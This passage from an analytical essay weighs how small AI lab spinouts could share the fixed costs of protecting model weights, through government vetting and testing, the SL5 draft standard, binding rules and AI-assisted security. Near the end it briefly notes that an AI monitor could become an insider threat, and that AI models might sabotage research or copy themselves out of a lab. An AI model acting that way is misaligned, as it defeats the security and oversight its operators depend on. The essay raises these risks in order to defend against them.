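Breaches at spinouts are also less likely to become public. Spinouts publish little software for outside researchers to inspect, and journalists watch them less closely. The OpenAI intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year after the whole staff had heard about it, and came out only because two people talked. A lab of 20 loyal shareholders might not notice a similar theft, or might keep it secret indefinitely.

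## Ways to share the fixed costs of security

The case for keeping secrets in large labs assumes that each lab pays for its own protection. But several labs could split a fixed cost, or somebody else could pay it. If k labs divide the fixed part F equally, each of them pays

F/k + v × n

where v is still the cost per employee and n the number of employees. With the earlier invented figures ($40 million fixed, $20,000 per employee), ten labs of 50 people would each pay $5 million, or $100,000 per employee. A single lab of 500 pays exactly the same per employee. So if labs could share every fixed cost, ten small ones would be as cheap to protect as one company with all their staff.

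Labs can realistically share only some of the fixed costs of security. Rivals wouldn't give one security team access to all their secrets, and some of the work, such as deciding who may use the weights, is different at each lab. There are four main ways to share some of these costs.

| Route | Who pays | Cost it could remove | What stays with the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government help | Taxpayers | Deep vetting, threat intelligence, attack testing, secure buildings | Access limits, daily monitoring, slower research |
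| Common designs | A non-profit group, plus companies that lend staff time | Working out what to build | Building and running it |
| Binding rules | The labs | The disadvantage of being slower than less careful rivals | All the security work, plus the paperwork |
| AI that does security work | Model developers first, then their customers | Expert labour | Choosing what to check, approving fixes, watching the AI |

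### What a government could provide

A lab can see attacks on its own network, but it can't see which companies a foreign intelligence service plans to attack next, as a government sometimes can. According to Constantin, the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, told the *Financial Times* that spies target big technology firms "in the same way" as countries.

Large AI labs have started to build their own counterintelligence staff, who find and stop spies. Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Those 56 people outnumber Discovery Loop's entire staff. AI companies now pay former intelligence officers $500,000, and at that rate the 33 people hired in 2026 would cost $16.5 million a year, about 40 per cent of Discovery Loop's whole $41 million programme. If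 a government did part of this work for every lab, the small labs would save the most relative to their size.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The same month, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre, an office that would pool what several agencies know.

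Information alone may not help a small lab much. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, drew on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Interviewees complained that agencies' warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. The researchers suggested a single contact agency and short declassified extracts from secret reports. They also warned that too much information can crowd out the warnings that matter. A lab with one security engineer would be overwhelmed long before a lab with a counterintelligence department. Security clearances would let some employees read the secret reports in full, but only in a secure room, and they could not tell uncleared colleagues what they had learned.

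Vetting is the service that labs would find hardest to replace, because only a government can search its own intelligence files. Mitch and colleagues describe three versions:

- The government investigates an employee fully, grants a clearance and keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism records afterwards. This is open only to American citizens.
- The government checks for specific risks, such as ties to a foreign intelligence service, and leaves the decision to the lab. This could include foreigners but would need new legal authority.
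- The lab submits names and gets back a pass or a fail. Chemical plants used to do this against a terrorism watchlist, and it identified at least ten people with suspected links. The legal authority for that programme lapsed in 2023.

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in a 2025 talk that US security clearances are too slow for the AI industry and that a very high share of its technical staff are not US citizens (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). A citizenship rule would hurt a small lab more than a large one. If the rule excluded five researchers at a lab of 43, nearly an eighth of the staff could no longer do the main work, whereas a lab of thousands could move excluded researchers to other projects.

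Attack testing would be easier to extend. The National Security Agency (NSA) already tests some defence contractors for free, and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, does the same for some other organisations. Commercial tests usually last two or three months, but one CISA test of a federal agency lasted eight. CISA's testers can also use classified reports to imitate foreign intelligence services. Such testing is close to what RAND wants at SL4, and a spinout could hardly buy it. The obstacle is staff, as Mitch and colleagues report shortages on the military's teams, and CISA lost testers in the spending cuts of early 2025.

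Buildings are the largest fixed cost. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a plan for a national effort towards SL5, written by people who had also worked on RAND's security levels. The White House would coordinate the effort over two to three years. The NSA would help audit the labs' software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove them correct. The Defense or Energy Department would study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, build a small pilot that only runs finished models, and then build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the sites, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. In an emergency, the pilot could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

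No spinout could pay for such a site itself, so in principle spinouts have the most to gain from sharing one. But the plan has no rule for who gets space, and a government would probably admit the labs with the strongest models first. Putting several labs' files in one place also creates a bigger prize for a thief. In the contest model, a prize four times as valuable requires four times the defence to keep the thief's chances the same. That matters less for weights, since a thief who already has one strong model gains little from three more like it. A shared site is therefore more worthwhile for weights than for insights that differ from lab to lab.

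Very little of this existed by December 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created classified NSA tests of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary government review before release, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first (Pillsbury). Labs of any size that run the affected software would benefit. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), the order also gives more cybersecurity tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but the committee's list doesn't include small AI labs. These summaries mention no funding for a lab's vetting, guards or buildings, and there is no public sign that work on an SL5 data centre has begun.

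### A design that every lab can use

Without a common design, each lab's engineers would have to work out separately how to shield a room from radio signals or split a sensitive job between two people. The SL5 Task Force works out these designs once for all labs, and its draft standard concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place. The group had about 40 members in May 2025. By March 2026 it had a technical track of 100 people and a separate track of industry executives.

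Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as a list of changes to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what SL5 adds. A young lab probably doesn't follow it, so it would have to start with the catalogue before the draft could help.

Design is also a small part of the cost. If the design work took ten engineers a year, it would cost $4 million at the assumed $400,000 each. A free standard would then save the small lab about a tenth of the $41 million its programme costs in one year. The lab would still have to pay for the walls, guards and shielded racks.

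One SL5 requirement would be easier for small labs to meet than for large ones. A lab would keep each copy of the weights in a closed-off system inside a single building, and use encrypted disks to move out anything too large for the system's narrow outgoing connection. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres. Incumbents that want to do that would have to change how they work, but a spinout with one cluster would be little affected.

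The shared draft also has gaps. Nobody knows whether software can reliably detect poisoned training data, or whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state. If many labs adopt the same design, a mistake in it will affect all of them.

Thiergart suggested in her talk that governments could reward labs that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Those rewards suit a company that builds its own data centres. A spinout that rents its computers would benefit only if its provider passed on the savings. The published draft is still version 0.1, and no lab appears to have put it into practice.

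### Rules that bind every lab

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American systems of compulsory or contractual security standards, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. Government agencies set up most of them and industry groups set up the rest, because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. On the electricity grid, for example, a utility that neglects reliability can cause a blackout far beyond its own customers. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry wrote voluntary standards, but some companies didn't follow them. In 2005, two years after an even larger blackout, Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to enforce its standards.

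A security failure at a chemical plant would harm people outside the company. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a high-risk site, and a company that counts only its own losses ignores the harm to them. A lab that uses the Gordon and Loeb model to decide how much to spend protecting its weights also leaves out harm to outsiders.

This history is good evidence that regulators in other industries distrusted market incentives, but weaker evidence that their rules worked. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which system gave the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies protect themselves. They did find that outside audits matter. The American health department at first relied mostly on companies' own assessments, and when it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors had also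 vouched for their own security, and audits in 2019 found some without multifactor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

A security rule removes the fear that a careful lab will fall behind a careless one, though it doesn't pay any of the fixed costs of security. That fear is probably the main reason the rich labs are still near SL3.

#### The objection about small firms

Compliance also has fixed costs. If the paperwork, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), a lab with 43 employees pays $116,000 per employee and a lab with 5,300 pays $943. A rule meant to protect secrets could therefore push small labs to close or join an incumbent.

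According to the RAND study, many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, report that the security rules for defence work keep them out, and some have given up on such contracts. Flexible rules, which set a goal and let each company choose how to meet it, can also be hard on small firms. Small health-care providers, for example, struggled to write the risk assessments that such rules require. A detailed checklist may be cheaper for a lab with one security engineer, even if some items don't suit it.

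But Discovery Loop has far more money than a typical small defence contractor. Spending $5 million a year would use 0.4 per cent of its $1.2 billion seed round annually. The objection is much stronger for a lab that has raised $20 million, which would spend a quarter of its money on compliance in a single year.

#### What size thresholds do

The usual reply is to exempt small companies or ask less of them. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme that sorts labs by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models. Above 10^26 operations, a lab would have to defend against states and accept test attacks by the government. Between 10^23 and 10^26, it would have to meet basic standards and undergo a yearly audit. Below that, it would certify itself, the method that failed in health care and defence. The scheme would also cap fines at a percentage of revenue, for example 2 per cent,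 so a spinout without sales would have little to fear except an order to stop work.

Existing rules use thresholds too, and they leave out most of the spinouts.

| Rule | Who has to protect model weights | The four spinouts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Probably none |
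| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Companies that offer a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | None without such a model on the EU market |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody, since the accord is voluntary and deals mainly with what models do | None signed |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights and to follow them, but it does not set a minimum level of security. The duty applies only to developers above a revenue threshold, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google far exceed. Ineffable and Discovery Loop did not exist for most or all of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had nothing to sell, and Thinking Machines released its first product only that October. All four could train a model above 10^26 operations this year without coming under the duty. Alphabet's stake in Discovery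 Loop would bring it under the duty only if the stake amounted to control.

In Europe, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the hardware they run on. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that follow it state which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused but still has to obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a spinout without sales can face a large fine.

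The code also lets small companies comply in simpler ways. The EU usually defines a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in revenue, regardless of how much money it has raised, unless a bigger company owns too much of it. Discovery Loop, which has 43 people and has raised $1.2 billion, could qualify.

Thresholds therefore address the objection about cost, but they largely exempt the most worrying kind of spinout, one with plenty of money, a dangerous model and no customers. Thresholds based on training compute also go out of date. If better algorithms keep halving the computing needed every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. A threshold based on what a model can do and how much money the lab holds would fit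 the risk better. For small labs with dangerous models, a government could keep the security requirements and subsidise the work of meeting them. Where American agencies can't relax the rules for small defence contractors, they already give them free advice and training.

The White House accord shows how standards can develop without small labs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may later become law. Spinouts may then have to follow standards they had no say in.

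### AI in place of security staff

Proving software correct has mostly been too expensive for anyone but governments and very large companies. Engineers write a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, and a computer checks each step. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. At the assumed $400,000 per person-year, that is $8 million, or a fifth of the small lab's fixed budget.

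AI could lower that cost by writing the proofs. A computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, so a lab could rely on the proofs without trusting the AI. The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to develop proof tools for organisations that have no specialists of their own. But each proof covers only the property it states. Even if a proof shows that a program can't crash on inputs up to a set size, an attacker might still find a longer input that crashes it or a different kind of flaw.

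Finding flaws takes expert labour too, and AI can already do some of that work. Thiergart mentioned in her talk that somebody used OpenAI's o3 model in May 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. According to the Institute for Progress, the share of companies with AI-powered cybersecurity management systems rose from 17 per cent in May 2023 to 55 per cent in August 2024. That suggests many companies can afford such tools, but it doesn't show how well the tools work.

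Fixes and proofs for open-source software are also easy to share. Once the maintainers publish the corrected version, a spinout that uses the software benefits without paying for the work.

AI could also replace some monitoring staff. Keeping two seats filled around the clock takes about ten people, so a lab would need only about five if an AI system did the work of one seat. The five people saved would be nearly 12 per cent of a 43-person lab's headcount and about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's. But the AI would need access to the lab's logs and perhaps the power to shut down machines, so it could become an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues expect later versions of their standard to deal with AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab.

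Incumbents get the strongest models first because they make them. Hersman notes that Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability. During such a delay, a developer can search its own software for flaws with a tool that no spinout has. The June order may also make some spinouts wait longer than other companies, since it provides for "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the order has no criteria for choosing these partners, so a spinout can't know whether it would qualify.

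Attackers also benefit from AI tools, and they can often adopt them faster. The Institute for Progress points out that a criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out, whereas a defender has to test it, get approval and install it without breaking anything. When attackers can exploit a newly found flaw within hours, a lab that installs fixes once a week is exposed for most of the week. Small labs have fewer systems to update and fewer people who must approve the change, so they could install fixes faster than incumbents if they have someone available at all hours to do it.

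### Whether the gap narrows

The table below uses the cost formula to estimate roughly how each route would change the gap between labs of 50 and 5,000 people, with the same invented costs as before.

| Change | Cost per employee, lab of 50 | Cost per employee, lab of 5,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $820,000 | $28,000 | 29 |
| Somebody else pays half the fixed cost for both labs | $420,000 | $24,000 | 18 |
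| Both labs also pay $5 million for compliance | $920,000 | $29,000 | 32 |
| Only the large lab pays for compliance | $820,000 | $29,000 | 28 |
| AI halves all costs at both labs | $410,000 | $14,000 | 29 |
| AI halves all costs at the large lab only | $820,000 | $14,000 | 59 |

Government help and common designs would narrow the gap, because a saving of $20 million is half of the small lab's bill but only a seventh of the large lab's. Compliance costs barely change the ratio, with or without a threshold, so the argument about small firms matters mostly for labs with very little money. AI doesn't change the ratio if both labs get it at the same time, although the small lab saves far more per employee. The last row overstates the advantage of early access, which lasts only months, but the direction is probably right.

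I expect the security gap between large labs and spinouts to narrow against ordinary criminals, because better-checked open-source software and AI monitoring will probably reach small labs cheaply. Against states, the gap may well widen over the next few years, because the Task Force draws heavily on the large labs, no spinout has signed the White House accord, and the expensive help that would favour small labs, such as government vetting and secure sites, has only been proposed. Spinouts could cheaply improve their position by sending an engineer to the Task Force while its standard is still a draft.
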